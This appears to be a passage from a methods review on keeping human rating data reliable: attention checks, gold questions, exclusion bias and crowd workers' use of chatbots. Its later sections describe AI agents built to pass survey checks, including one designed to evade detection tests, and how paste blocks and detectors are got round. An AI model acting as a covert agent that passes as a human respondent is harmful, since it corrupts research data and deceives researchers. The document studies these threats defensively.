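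Checking whether a citation supports an answer is closer to fact-checking. *Assessing Support for the TREC 2024 RAG Track* (Thakur, Pradeep and colleagues, 2025) used judges trained by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. They read a sentence from an AI answer and the first passage it cited, then decided whether the passage supported the sentence fully, partly or not at all. On 22 topics they judged from scratch and agreed with GPT-4o 56% of the time. On 14 others they saw GPT-4o's verdict and could change it, and agreement was 72%. Corrected for chance, agreement (kappa) was about 0.33 and 0.57 respectively, calculated from the published label counts.

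The judges may have deferred to GPT-4o, or its verdicts may have helped them notice things they would have missed. The second explanation is plausible because another person re-judged 537 disagreements from both conditions and sided with GPT-4o more often than with the original judges. On the topics judged from scratch, this person matched GPT-4o 51% of the time and the judges 31%. Some judges had overlooked supporting text in the middle or at the end of a passage. But the two conditions used different topics, and the re-check left out cases where the judge and GPT-4o agreed, so it could not reveal errors that judges had copied from GPT-4o.

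### Why agreement rises without accuracy

A simple calculation shows how suggestions can raise agreement while leaving accuracy unchanged. Suppose raters judge true-or-false claims with 70% accuracy and make independent mistakes. Two of them agree when both are right or both are wrong:

0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 58%

Now they see suggestions from a model that is also right 70% of the time, and each rater copies it on a random 60% of the claims. Each rater is still right 70% of the time. But two raters both copy on 0.6 × 0.6 = 36% of the claims, where they always agree, and they agree on 58% of the rest:

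0.36 + 0.64 × 0.58 ≈ 73%

Agreement has risen by 15 percentage points, but no rater has become more accurate. A majority vote of five raters is now right about 73% of the time, instead of the roughly 84% expected if they answered independently, because raters who copy the model's suggestions repeat its mistakes.

Agreement with the model also rises, from 58% to 83%, when raters see its suggestions, so human review can appear to confirm an automatic judge's labels when raters are partly copying them. To avoid this, a team can collect some labels without suggestions and use only those to measure agreement and score the model. Raters who secretly consult a chatbot create the same problem but leave no record, as a later section discusses.

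Raters differ in how readily they accept suggestions. *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) asked 2,784 people to check emissions figures that an AI system had supposedly read from company reports. People with a favourable view of AI missed more errors than sceptics did. Raters caught 82% of errors such as swapped digits, but only 31% of those that required understanding the reporting rules. Seeing three wrong suggestions first did not make people more careful, and a bonus for the most accurate 10% had no clear effect.

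### "Cannot tell", training, reasons and time

Raters rarely say they cannot judge an item. In Resnick and colleagues' study, they chose "not enough information" less than 3% of the time, even when they had done no research. Gienapp and colleagues found that experts chose the neutral option more readily than crowd workers when pairs were hard to separate. Neither study compares the same task with and without such an option, so the option's effect on accuracy is unknown.

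Jain and colleagues asked raters to avoid "can't confidently assess" and scored it as an error, which counts an honest admission of uncertainty as a wrong verdict. A team can instead report the two separately. It would also help to offer "I found no reliable evidence" and "I don't understand the subject" as separate options, because more searching might resolve the first but not the second.

Evidence on training is mostly indirect. Resnick and colleagues gave workers a sample item and two attempts at a quiz on the instructions, but did not test the quiz's effect. They cite research in which two 75-minute lessons improved students' searching and reasoning. Jain and colleagues' raters, working without help, were 75.1% accurate in the first round and 82.7% accurate in a later one, after many had practised. By then the quotations no longer helped, and showing raters the checker's full output,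 including its verdict and confidence, made them less accurate. Practice may not explain all of the gain, because raters also worked more slowly in the later experiments, averaging 13 ratings an hour compared with 25 in the first.

Asking for a reason can bias the labels if only one verdict requires it. Beck and colleagues made half of their participants enter the correct figure whenever they rejected a suggestion. Those participants rejected fewer suggestions, whether right or wrong, and overall accuracy hardly changed (68% with the requirement and 66% without). In a truth-rating task, asking for a source only when a rater marks a claim "false" would give raters the same incentive to accept false claims. Requiring a link or quotation for "true" as well makes the effort for the two verdicts more equal and gives reviewers something to check, though none of these studies isolates the effect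 of this requirement on accuracy.

Minimum times mostly catch people who do not read at all. The 2020 study of scales required two seconds per statement, while Gienapp and colleagues rejected anyone who finished 15 pairs of answers in under ten minutes. Otherwise, time is only weakly linked to accuracy. Beck and colleagues found almost no direct correlation, although slower raters were somewhat more accurate after adjustment for age, attitudes to AI and other traits. Jain and colleagues' first-round raters spent a little over two minutes per sentence, so a team that asks raters to search online but pays them for only 30 seconds will probably get first impressions.

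## Finding and removing careless answers

Even a clear task with enough time attracts some answers that nobody thought about. Careless work takes several forms, which leave different traces:

| What the rater does | Trace in the data |
|---|---|
| Clicks at random | Gets about as many gold questions right as a guesser would; answers a repeated item differently; agrees with nobody in particular |
| Always picks the same option | Gives the same verdict to an obviously true and an obviously false claim |
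| Skims | Submits before anyone could have read the text; misses errors deep in long answers |
| Misunderstands the instructions | Makes the same type of mistake again and again, at a normal speed |
| Tires | Gets faster and less accurate as the session goes on |

Cuskley and Sulik (2024), in *The Burden for High-Quality Online Data Collection Lies With Researchers*, cite evidence that people speed up, write less and grow more careless towards the end of long questionnaires. They recommend sessions of 5 to 15 minutes, and about 20 at most. A rater who has misunderstood the task may only need better instructions.

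### What random answers do to the labels

Suppose 20% of raters answer a true-or-false question at random and the rest are 85% accurate. Overall accuracy falls from 85% to

0.8 × 0.85 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 78%

Random answers do more damage when one label is rare. Suppose 5% of claims are really false, careful raters judge every claim correctly, and 10% of all answers are random. The share of answers that say "false" is then

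0.9 × 0.05 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 9.5%

Suppose 5% of a model's claims are false, and 10% of the answers rating them are careless while the rest are correct. If the careless answers are random choices between "true" and "false", 9.5% of all answers will be "false". That is nearly double the true rate, and half of those "false" labels will be on true claims. If the careless answers are always "true" instead, only 4.5% of all answers will be "false". Random answers therefore make the model look less truthful than it is, while constant "true" answers make it look more truthful. Pew Research Center's *Assessing the Risks to Online Polls From Bogus Respondents* (2020) found that bogus respondents tended to approve of everything, so constant "true" answers are a realistic worry.

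Collecting several ratings per claim removes most random errors. In the second example, a majority of five independent raters would wrongly reject a true claim only about 0.1% of the time. Public leaderboards, where visitors vote for the better of two chatbot answers, are more vulnerable to bad votes. Zhao, Rush and Goyal (2024) showed in *Challenges in Trustworthy Human Evaluation of Chatbots* that if 10% of votes are careless or malicious, a model can move by up to five places in the rankings.

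### Attention checks

An attention check, such as an instruction to select a particular answer, shows whether a rater was reading at that moment. Zhang, Mille and colleagues (2022), in *A Needle in a Haystack*, gave an attention check to 200 experienced Mechanical Turk workers who were judging summaries, and 62 failed. Excluding them raised average agreement (alpha) from 0.25 to 0.41.

Attentive people fail these checks too. Cuskley and Sulik cite failure rates of 14% to 18% among motivated or supervised participants in person, and up to 28% among unmotivated ones. They exclude people only for failing more than one check. If a careful rater has a 10% chance of failing each check, a task with three checks would lose about 27% of its careful raters by excluding anyone who fails one, and about 3% by excluding only those who fail at least two. *The Hidden Cost of Using Amazon Mechanical Turk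 for Research* (2021) says its own checks may have been too sensitive and calculates that a two-failure rule would have flagged only 26 of 564 people.

Failure rates are hard to compare across studies because the checks differ so much. Among the surveys that *Learning to Pay Attention* (2026) analyses, one told people to mark "strongly agree", and another asked whether they agreed that they were not reading the questions.

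Many careless raters also pass attention checks. Pew Research Center found that most bogus respondents passed both an attention check and a speeding check. One reason, according to *A General Model for Aggregating Annotations* (2023), is that workers can easily tell such checks from real items and can pass them while doing the real task badly. In *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026), a study of German TikTok comments, one candidate passed the attention checks but had an average kappa of only 0.13 with the other raters on whether a comment portrayed immigrants negatively. The researchers dropped this person, though low agreement alone can't show whether a rater was careless or understood "negative" differently. AI models can also pass attention checks, which the next section covers.

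Large projects can use attention tests to decide when raters are ready to start. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) describes a preference dataset for which 9.4% of the training tasks were attention tests. The team removed raters who failed two, and a group of 500 could not begin the real work until it had passed at least 85% of its tests. Raters later had to justify 28% of their choices in writing. In total, the team removed more than 350 people for repeated failures.

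### Gold questions

Gold questions test the work itself, so they can also reveal misunderstanding and lack of knowledge. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (Liu, Cai and colleagues, 2025) compared gold questions with attention checks. Ninety Prolific workers each chose the safer of two AI responses in nine pairs, two of which were tests. For half the workers, the tests were ordinary pairs with a clear answer, and for the other half, the same pairs contained an instruction to pick a particular response.

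| Type of test | Accuracy on other items, passed all tests | Accuracy on other items, failed at least one |
|---|---|---|
| Gold questions | 92.2% | 81.1% |
| Attention checks | 90.3% | 83.3% |

Workers who passed gold questions were 11 points more accurate than those who failed them, compared with a 7-point gap for attention checks. With 45 people in each half, the difference between those gaps could easily be due to chance. One attention check also told workers to choose a response explaining how to upset a former partner, although the task was to choose the safer response, so a conscientious worker might have failed it. Workers who failed either type of test still got more than four out of five other items right, so discarding all their answers loses many correct ones.

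Two gold questions are too few to tell whether an individual worker is careless. In the truthfulness studies by Roitero and colleagues, workers had to give an obviously false statement a lower score than an obviously true one. Someone clicking at random would pass this test 33% of the time on a three-level scale, 42% on six levels and almost 50% on a slider from 0 to 100. If a task allowed three attempts, the chance of passing on six levels would rise to 80%. Anyone who gives every statement the same score fails the test. Soprano reports that in one such study, 46 of 334 workers repeatedly failed the quality checks and could not finish.

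Liu and colleagues recommend a few dozen gold questions, up to about a hundred, that look like the other items and have indisputable answers. Some should be harder, because *How Many Workers to Ask?* (2014) found that good and poor workers differed clearly on harder tasks but very little on easy ones. A claim that gives the wrong date for Marie Curie's chemistry prize would make a good gold question because it is certainly false, but most raters would have to look it up.

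Liu and colleagues used the pairs that a reward model was most certain about as gold questions. For factual claims, this could turn an error that the model shares with people into a gold answer, so each gold answer needs to come from a reliable source rather than the model. A wrong gold answer is especially harmful because raters who answer correctly then fail the check.

*A Survey on Task Assignment in Crowdsourcing* (2021) warns that workers can also collectively identify gold questions and make an effort only on those. This is easier when the same few questions keep reappearing, so a team can reduce the risk by replacing them regularly.

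Gold questions can improve workers' answers as well as measure their quality, if workers are told how they did. *The Challenge of Variable Effort Crowdsourcing and How Visible Gold Can Help* (Hettiachchi, Schaekermann and colleagues, 2021) tested five common practices on the task of drawing boxes around faces in photographs. Only gold questions with feedback improved quality. A refined version, with warnings and bonuses tied to performance, raised accuracy by 7.5% over the baseline. The workers didn't judge facts, but feedback could also correct a misunderstood instruction in a truth-rating task. The gold questions would need to include true and false claims in similar numbers, or workers may learn to expect one answer.

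### Repeated items

Showing a rater the same item twice tests consistency without needing a known answer. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people compared pairs of AI responses and repeated 75 comparisons three days later. They preferred the same response 68.0% of the time. This rate was 73.9% when they had first called one response much better and 58.6% when they had called it slightly better. The researchers therefore tested models only on the strong preferences. Some of the changed answers probably came from careful people who had no firm preference, so an inconsistent answer is weak evidence of carelessness.

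A few repeats will also miss a rater who is careless only some of the time. Someone who clicks at random on 20% of true-or-false items, and is otherwise consistent, gives the same answer twice with probability

0.8² + (1 − 0.8²) × 0.5 = 82%

Such a rater has a 37% chance of answering all five repeated items consistently, and a rater who always chooses "true" is certain to do so.

Raters who misunderstand a question can also pass consistency checks. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) points out that a rater who always takes "helpful" to mean "informative" will look highly reliable. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), raters scored the similarity of two responses on a five-point scale and later saw some pairs again in reverse order. No repeated score changed by more than one point, yet different raters' scores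 for similarity of meaning correlated at only 0.445.

Asking raters the same question twice is most useful where experts disagree. A theoretical analysis in *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) found that checking raters against their own earlier answers can reveal more about their effort than checking them against an expert, especially when preferences are close to evenly split. For factual claims with documented answers, gold questions (questions with known answers) test accuracy directly.

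Teams can combine several checks so that one mistake doesn't exclude anyone. The project described in *CrowdWorkSheets* (2022) put one attention check, two repeated items and two gold items into each batch of 40 questions. It dropped batches with two or more failed checks, which made up 12% of the data.

### Minimum times

Zhang and colleagues found one worker who finished most tasks in less time than it would take to read the article at 130 words a minute. Removing that worker raised the group's alpha from 0.396 to 0.454.

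Reading time was much less effective as a general filter. In a later task, 276 unscreened workers had an alpha of 0.080. Keeping only the 25 who had exceeded the suggested reading time and completed at least three tasks hardly changed alpha.

Checking for fast answers can wrongly flag people who read quickly, and careless raters can pass the check by waiting. Total time is also hard to interpret. Cuskley and Sulik note that a rater who took two hours may have been watching television or may have opened the page long before starting. They prefer to record the time between clicks and whether the rater left the window.

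Reading patterns may be more informative than time spent, because a rater who spends a long time on a pair of responses may be careful or just unable to decide. *Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025) found that re-reading was more common among raters who agreed with each other. Going back and forth between the two responses at least twice was more common among those who disagreed, probably because they were undecided.

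### Did the raters who passed agree with experts?

A qualification test screens raters before the paid work begins. Zhang and colleagues built one of the most thorough, starting with 200 workers who already had at least 1,000 approved tasks and an approval rate of 99% or more. The researchers trained the workers, had them judge summaries on six qualities and checked the workers' answers against their own. Only 26 passed, each with at most one mistake. They could then take an endurance test of about an hour's further work, which 12 finished. The process cost $514, or about $43 for each of the 12.

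Eight of the 12 completed the final task, which was to score how much information two summaries had in common. Their alpha was 0.534, compared with 0.080 for the unscreened workers. Eight workers recruited through CloudResearch reached 0.513 without this test, so the platform's own screening gave much of the same benefit.

The qualified workers' high agreement with one another did not establish that their scores were right. On a sample of 50 questions, their median scores had a correlation of 0.03 with the experts' scores. The 95% confidence interval ran from −0.61 to 0.65, about as wide as one would expect from ten observations, so the workers may have matched the experts fairly well or not at all. GPT-4's scores had a correlation of 0.83 with the experts' scores (0.41 to 0.96), so the experts' scores were not simply noise.

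One possible reason is that the qualification test differed from the final task. Workers qualified by giving yes-or-no verdicts on qualities such as grammar and faithfulness, then had to score shared information from 1 to 5. *A Survey on Task Assignment in Crowdsourcing* recommends that a qualification test cover the different questions in the real task and be hard enough that nobody can pass without understanding the instructions. A team collecting truth labels also needs to compare the qualified raters with experts on new claims, using a sample large enough to give a narrow confidence interval.

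### Approval ratings, pay and bonuses

A common rule on Mechanical Turk is to accept only workers with an approval rate of at least 95% and at least 500 approved tasks. The Psychonomic Society's *High quality MTurk data* traces this rule to experiments by Peer and colleagues. Later evidence suggests the rule is too lenient.

Kummerfeld (2021), in *Quantifying and Avoiding Unfair Qualification Labour in Crowdsourcing*, gave two language tasks to workers with different records. The harder task was to mark every mention of two people or things in a document, and fewer than 25% of workers with approval rates below 99% did it well. In a follow-up with workers who had at least a 99% approval rate and 1,000 approved tasks, 65% (60 of 92) did well. The strict filter helped, but it still let in many workers who did poorly.

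The filter also excludes capable newcomers and people whose work a client rejected unfairly. Another common requirement is 5,000 approved tasks. Kummerfeld estimates from workers' posts that reaching this number takes about two and a quarter months of mostly badly paid work.

Higher pay has improved the quality of answers in some studies but not others. Kummerfeld's easier task turned out to pay far more per hour than the harder one, yet workers with approval rates below 99% still did poorly on it. Hettiachchi and colleagues found no improvement from bonuses or from paying per face. They cite other research in which money improved quality when extra effort could produce a better answer, mainly among moderately engaged workers. Extra effort can produce a better answer when workers look up a claim, but bonuses did not make people more accurate in the earlier studies of fresh news and emissions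 figures.

A bonus for passing gold questions can also encourage raters to do just enough to pass. In a mathematical analysis by Liu and colleagues, uncertainty about whether a rater will pass shrinks exponentially with the number of gold questions, n, if the rater's effort is fixed. If raters adjust their effort to the test, it shrinks only in proportion to 1/√(n log n), so going from 10 gold questions to 100 reduces it by a factor of about 4.5. Pay therefore cannot replace the other controls, though very low pay for a long task can make carelessness worse.

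### The dispute over Webb and Tangney's data

In 2022 the psychologists Webb and Tangney reported that only 14 (2.6%) of the 529 respondents to their mental-health survey on Mechanical Turk had provided valid data. They described these 14 as the only human beings in the sample. Others repeated the figure as if it applied to the whole platform.

Cuskley and Sulik replied that most of the 529 had never taken part. According to their account, 193 were ineligible, 136 failed a quiz on the consent form and 44 gave up. The researchers then excluded people for failed attention checks, response times and unusual answers to open questions. (The published counts for all the exclusions add up to 529, which would leave nobody, so they can't be an exact breakdown.)

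The critics also objected to treating failed attention checks as evidence of bots. About 10% of the remaining respondents failed them, which is lower than the rates cited for in-person studies. The survey took up to 50 minutes, and Cuskley and Sulik estimate that it paid about $6. It asked people to write ten sentences about themselves, and the researchers treated repeated statements, such as plans to marry, as suspicious, though many people in their early twenties have such plans. Sulik told the Association for Psychological Science that using raw Mechanical Turk data was like drinking from a river fed by a sewer. The study required an approval rate above 95% but did not filter by location. A second reply, *Too Anecdotal to Be True?*, also blamed choices in the design and data collection.

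The critics are right that the 2.6% figure is weak evidence about Mechanical Turk in general. But even after excluding people who were ineligible, failed the quizzes or gave up, only 14 of the remaining 156 respondents (9%) were valid. Other estimates of data quality are far higher. *The micro-task market for lemons* (Ahler, Roush and Sood, 2021) did not find widespread bots, but judged 25% to 35% of its Mechanical Turk data to be of dubious quality. Cuskley and Sulik themselves cite a figure of about 40% for workers recruited without extra filters.

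Cuskley and Sulik's claim that researchers are responsible for data quality also has limits. In Kay's platform comparison, Mechanical Turk respondents still gave contradictory answers after screening. But a small pilot would have revealed the problem both there and in Webb and Tangney's study. Cuskley and Sulik calculate that a 30-person pilot would have given Webb and Tangney at most one usable respondent, a good reason to stop and redesign the survey.

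### How exclusions change the results

Removing careless raters after collecting their answers changes the makeup of the remaining group as well as how careful it is. Ghafouri and colleagues re-analysed two datasets of human feedback and found that inconsistent raters' judgments leaned in a particular direction. Excluding the most inconsistent raters reversed the majority verdict on whether content was harmful for 18.6% of prompts and shifted average ratings by 13.2 points on a 100-point scale. They did not establish which set of results was correct, and judgments of harm involve values, so factual labels may shift less.

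Exclusions can also make little difference. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) repeated its analysis without people who gave the same answer to all 20 texts. One main result moved from 0.339 to 0.343 and another from 0.129 to 0.120. A team can't know in advance whether exclusions will change its results much, so it should calculate them with and without the exclusions.

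Gold questions can introduce a political bias. Suppose a crowd contains 50 supporters of each of two parties, and all the gold questions are false claims that flatter Party A. If 30% of Party A's supporters and 10% of Party B's fail and are removed, 35 supporters of Party A and 45 of Party B remain. Choosing gold claims that appeal equally to both sides reduces this risk.

Excluding raters because they disagree with the others raises agreement almost automatically. Zhang and colleagues applied such a statistical filter to their unscreened workers. Agreement (alpha) was 0.380 when they kept 19.2% of the workers and 0.754 when they kept 7.6%. The stricter filter left 12 of the 30 tasks with no ratings at all, and it could also have removed the only people who had noticed an error.

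Different methods identify different numbers of bad respondents. Pew Research Center's *No Easy Fix for Bogus Respondents in Online Opt-In Polls* (2026) compared trap questions about unlikely behaviour, a commercial fraud-detection service and matching against voter records. The service and the voter records flagged far more cases than the trap questions. A team that tries several methods and keeps the one whose result it prefers can therefore change its conclusion without improving the data.

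Some workers quit before any rule for removing careless answers applies to them. In the truthfulness study that Soprano describes, 188 of the 334 workers who accepted the task gave up, 115 of them before judging any statements. In Kummerfeld's harder task, 657 people returned the task after opening it, and 216 completed it.

To limit these biases, a team should write its exclusion rules before looking at the labels and keep the removed answers in a separate file. It should also collect replacement ratings for claims that lost raters. Otherwise some verdicts will be based on ratings from five people and others on ratings from one or two.

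## Preventing and detecting the use of AI models by raters

A rater who asks a chatbot for every verdict can pass attention checks, gold questions and minimum-time requirements, and may look like one of the best raters in the pool. Checks for carelessness are therefore little help in telling whether a label is a person's judgment or a model's.

Raters can use AI in two ways. In an AI-assisted response, a person takes part but gets some or all of the answer from a model. An AI agent respondent is software that completes the whole task without a person. *Recognising, Anticipating, and Mitigating LLM Pollution of Online Behavioural Research* (Rilla, Werner and colleagues, 2025) describes a continuum between the two, since people can hand over anything from translating one sentence to completing a whole study. The two still need different controls, because an identity check may keep out an agent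 without an account but won't stop a verified person from using a chatbot in another tab.

Some AI help is harmless, and a rater who asks a model to explain a difficult sentence may judge it better. In *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?*, Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues (2026) asked researchers when they would accept crowd workers using AI. Of the 120 who answered, 22 named polishing the language and ten named factual tasks. But if a rater copies a model's verdict, the model's mistakes end up in the labels, as happened with the AI suggestions discussed earlier.

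### How common AI help is in written tasks

The earliest of these estimates dates from June 2023, about six months after OpenAI released ChatGPT. For *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, Veselovsky, Ribeiro and West (2023) paid 44 Mechanical Turk workers $1 per summary to condense abstracts of medical papers. They trained a classifier mainly on 128 summaries that people had written before ChatGPT existed and 320 that ChatGPT wrote from the same instructions. The classifier was right 99% of the time on summaries held back for testing. It gave 21 of the 46 new summaries a more than 50% chance of being AI-written, and 15 of those a chance of at least 98%.

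Keystroke records gave some support to the classifier's results. Workers had typed only five of the summaries without pasting anything, and the classifier flagged none of those at the stricter cut-off. Five is too few to prove much, since a classifier that wrongly flagged 45% of human summaries would still flag none of the five about one time in 20. The summaries with pasted text are better evidence. In 13 of them, the pasted text shared little wording with the abstract, and the classifier flagged ten of those 13.

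The same group repeated the task with 161 people on Prolific four to six weeks later. *Prevalence and Prevention of Large Language Model Use in Crowd Work* (Veselovsky, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) reports three estimates of the overall share of summaries written with a language model, all based on the classifier's probabilities and all between 33% and 35%. The classifier flagged 55% of the summaries in which people had pasted text and 9% of the others.

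*Chatbots Are Undermining Crowdsourced Research in the Behavioral Sciences* looked for AI use in typing records instead of writing style. In three Prolific studies between May and July 2025, a tool flagged people who pasted text or pressed far too few keys for the length of their answer. The researchers then checked by hand whether each flagged person could have typed the answer. About 9% of the 928 participants had submitted something they probably had not typed, despite measures to deter this. This figure may overstate AI use, since some participants may have copied from a website or another person.

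These participants outperformed the rest by up to 1.5 standard deviations. If scores follow a bell curve, an average member of the group would beat about 93% of the others at the largest gap. Gold questions in a truth-rating task could therefore favour people who get outside help over honest raters who make more mistakes.

*A Penny for Your Prompts* reports the widest range of suspected AI use. Xu and Malkin recruited 250 people for five versions of a survey about drones and privacy, which ran in July and August 2025. They suspected AI use if people copied survey text and pasted in text from elsewhere (at least ten words each), pasted something for every open question, or said they had used AI. In the basic version, they suspected four of 50 people on Prolific and 41 of 49 on Mechanical Turk.

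| Data collected | Platform | Task | Evidence of AI use | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2023 | Mechanical Turk | Summarize a medical abstract | Classifier | 33–46% |
| Summer 2023 | Prolific | Same task | Classifier | 33–35% |
| May–July 2025 | Prolific | Written answers in three studies | Typing records, checked by hand | About 9% |
| July–August 2025 | Prolific | Survey on drones | Copying and pasting, or admission | 8% |
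| July–August 2025 | Mechanical Turk | Same survey | Same evidence | 83.7% |

### Why the estimates differ

AI use on Prolific seems to have fallen from a third to under a tenth, but the tasks and detection methods also changed. Summarizing a medical abstract is tedious and a chatbot can do it easily, so people have more reason to use one for that than for saying how they feel about drones, which takes little effort. A classifier can detect AI style even in retyped text, which a check for pasting would miss. The samples are also small. With four suspected cases among 50 people, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 2% to 19%.

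Careless "yes" answers to the question about AI use can explain little of the Mechanical Turk figure, because copying and pasting alone flagged 39 of the 49. But 41% of the Mechanical Turk participants had closely related internet addresses, which suggests coordinated groups. The figure may reflect a few such groups more than crowd workers in general.

Counting any copying or pasting as possible AI use gives a higher figure. In a Prolific pilot by Rilla and colleagues, 45% of participants copied or pasted something on a page with an open question. Some may only have looked up a word, so 45% is closer to an upper limit on AI use.

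Surveys of habits measure the share of people who use AI, which can be much higher than the share of submissions that involve it. Stanford Graduate School of Business reports a survey of Prolific participants in which about two-thirds said they had never used AI for open-ended questions, and about a quarter said they sometimes used it for help with writing. If a third of people used AI in one task out of ten, only about 3% of submissions would involve it. Sehgal and colleagues' figure of 1%, based on ChatGPT histories, is even lower, but their method could not detect help from other companies' chatbots, and people who agree to share their histories may use AI differently from those who refuse.

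### The missing evidence on rating work

No published study appears to have directly measured how often raters, including the contractors who rate answers for AI companies, use AI to judge AI answers or check facts. Researchers have mostly studied written text because it has a style and leaves a typing record, while a click on "true" looks the same whether a person or an AI chose it. Velutharambath and colleagues conclude that little is known about how AI use varies between types of task.

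It is hard to guess whether the rate is higher or lower in rating work. Someone who only wants to finish a true-or-false task can click at random faster than they can ask a chatbot. But proper fact-checking takes longer than asking one. Jain and colleagues' raters spent a little over two minutes per sentence, while a chatbot can return a verdict in seconds. Raters who must pass gold questions to keep their jobs have even more reason to use a chatbot.

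Xu and Malkin's survey included a multiple-choice question that tested whether people had understood a paragraph. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all answered it correctly, but 67% of suspected AI users did, compared with 91% of other respondents. Xu and Malkin suggest that some people used AI for the written answers and then clicked carelessly through the rest. If raters do the same, a suspicious written explanation may be more a sign that the rater chose the label carelessly than that they copied it from an AI model.

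However, 41 of the 46 suspected AI users came from Mechanical Turk, while 145 of the 153 others came from Prolific. The comparison is therefore largely between platforms, and earlier studies found that careless answers were much more common on Mechanical Turk.

### The dispute over AI agents

The dispute began in 2025 with Westwood's AI agent, which passed standard survey checks. Van der Stigchel, Strauch and colleagues then reported signs of AI agents in a reaction-time experiment (*Will online behavioral research follow the fate of online survey research?*, 2026). Several of their 39 Prolific participants had response patterns close to computer-simulated data. This suggests, but does not prove, that software gave those answers.

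Rothschild and colleagues reply that an agent's abilities are not evidence of how many agents are taking part. They separate three cases that they say the debate has mixed up: people who get help with answers, agents that complete a survey after a person gives them the link, and agents that work inside a survey panel with no human involved. Passing one survey's checks does not show that an agent working alone in a panel could also escape the platform's long-term tracking of its members.

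The distinction is sound, but the letter contains no measurements of its own, and the journal that published Westwood's study rejected the letter. Rothschild and colleagues also object that Westwood withheld the agent's code. Westwood likewise objects that Prolific has not released its detector.

In *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*, the seven-platform comparison described earlier, the researchers also asked independent experts to build agents that would avoid detection. The tests caught all six agents whose designers did not know what the survey contained. They never caught a seventh, whose designer knew the tests and could practise on them.

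That agent cost $6.23 per survey, while participants earned $1. Tchernichovski and Jacoby (2026) argue in *From authenticity ecosystems to human–AI hybrid societies* that cost currently keeps such agents out but is falling quickly. Cost gives less protection in better-paid work. The agent needed 22.5 minutes, and a rater paid $20 an hour would earn $7.50 in that time, more than the agent cost to run. This comparison leaves out the cost of building the agent, and a rating task would need a different agent.

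A low agent rate does not rule out AI help, because the tests may miss people who only use a model to improve their own answers. The tests also caught fewer agents when a person helped the agent. They missed a third of these runs with ChatGPT Atlas, OpenAI's AI browser, though a flaw in the survey design may have contributed.

### What requests and obstacles achieved

*Prevalence and Prevention* reports the largest of these prevention experiments. In July 2023, the researchers randomly assigned 720 Prolific workers to nine versions of the summary task. The versions combined three forms of request (none, a hint to use one's own words, and a direct request not to use AI) with three ways of showing the abstract (as ordinary text, as an image, and as text with copying and pasting disabled).

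The classifier put AI use at 27.6% with no request and ordinary text. A direct request and an image together reduced it to 15.9%. Each version had about 80 people, so the difference is roughly 22 people versus 13. In an analysis of all 720 people, the direct request, the image and the block on pasting each reduced AI use significantly. The hint lowered it by only 2 percentage points, which could easily be chance.

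Asking people afterwards whether they had used AI missed most of its use. Of the 31 participants who finished impossibly fast or left traces of ChatGPT's web page in their text, only 11 admitted using AI. Another 31 of the remaining 689 admitted it, for a total of 42 of 720, or about 6%.

Less AI use did not make the summaries better. Summaries that the classifier flagged as AI-written kept 40% of the abstract's key terms, compared with 31% for the others. Directly asking people not to use AI reduced the share of key terms kept, and the effect was similar among summaries that seemed to be human-written. The researchers suspect that people who were asked this also avoided copying useful phrases from the abstract.

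In *A Penny for Your Prompts*, blocking copying and pasting had a worse side effect. On Mechanical Turk, suspected AI use was 83.7% without the block and at least 27.5% with it. But of the people who were blocked, 29% gave answers such as "yes" to open questions or wrote something unrelated, and 14% left no keystroke record, perhaps because they had switched off the script that blocked pasting. Some of the drop in AI use may also not be real, since the block removed the main evidence for detecting it. Xu and Malkin advise against blocking, though they think it might work better on other platforms.

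They also tried asking Prolific participants not to use AI. Four of 50 people were suspected of using it without the request and none of 50 with it, a difference too small to separate from chance. The request had a clearer effect on AI agents, which Xu and Malkin ran themselves in February 2026. Anthropic's Claude agent completed 17 of 30 surveys without the request and none of 30 with it. Perplexity's agent completed 21 without it and 7 with it, and Google's Gemini agent refused every survey. When required to state which AI they had used, the Claude and Perplexity agents almost always disclosed that they were AI. These were commercial products with built-in restrictions, so agents made for cheating may behave differently.

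Some of these obstacles are poorly suited to truth rating. Showing a claim as an image, for example, slows honest checking because raters cannot copy an unfamiliar name into a search engine. Images also offer less protection than in 2023, because people can now give a chatbot a screenshot. Asking raters not to use AI takes almost no effort, but the request has to specify what they may use. "Do not use AI" is unclear when search engines place AI-written summaries above their results. A better instruction would allow web searches, require raters to open at least one source, and forbid asking any AI model for the verdict.

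### What researchers do about it

Velutharambath and colleagues surveyed 155 researchers, mostly in language technology, between August 2025 and March 2026. Of the 100 who had collected written answers from crowd workers, 44 had noticed AI use. The share was 60% among researchers with more than five years of such experience. People who had encountered the problem may have been more likely to respond, but researchers cannot report AI use they failed to notice. Nine of the 155 said they had used AI to fill in parts of the survey.

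Of the 44 researchers, 41 had expected AI use and 31 had taken precautions, most often warnings (21) and attention checks (19). Attention checks are a poor defence. Prolific's *How do I prevent AI-generated responses in my study?* cites research in which AI passed about 99.8% of them. Ten researchers took no precautions, and five of them said they did not know what to do.

The signs that researchers relied on were also weak. Of the 44, 28 mentioned AI-like style and 28 mentioned unusually fast work. But speed is a poor indicator of AI use. In Xu and Malkin's survey, suspected AI users took longer than the others, with a median of about ten minutes against six, though the difference was not statistically significant. In the nine-version experiment, people who admitted using AI were about 22% faster.

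When they suspected AI use, 25 of the 44 researchers removed the answers and 12 kept them with a flag (researchers could name more than one approach). Six kept them without any special treatment, so later users of those datasets cannot tell which answers are affected. Seventeen researchers rejected workers' submissions, which can leave an honest person unpaid. Prolific says its suggested methods can help researchers decide what to exclude but are not grounds for rejecting a participant.

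### Signs in written explanations

Asking raters for a short explanation gives a team some text and typing to examine. Reading the text is not enough. In a study by Lebrun, Temtsin and colleagues (2024), *Detecting the corruption of online questionnaires by artificial intelligence*, people judged correctly 76% of the time whether a human or an AI had written a survey answer. Suppose 9% of explanations come from AI, and a reader is right 76% of the time on both kinds. The share of the reader's accusations that are correct is

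(0.09 × 0.76) / (0.09 × 0.76 + 0.91 × 0.24) ≈ 24%

Three out of four accused raters would be innocent. AI models have also improved since that study, so readers may now do worse.

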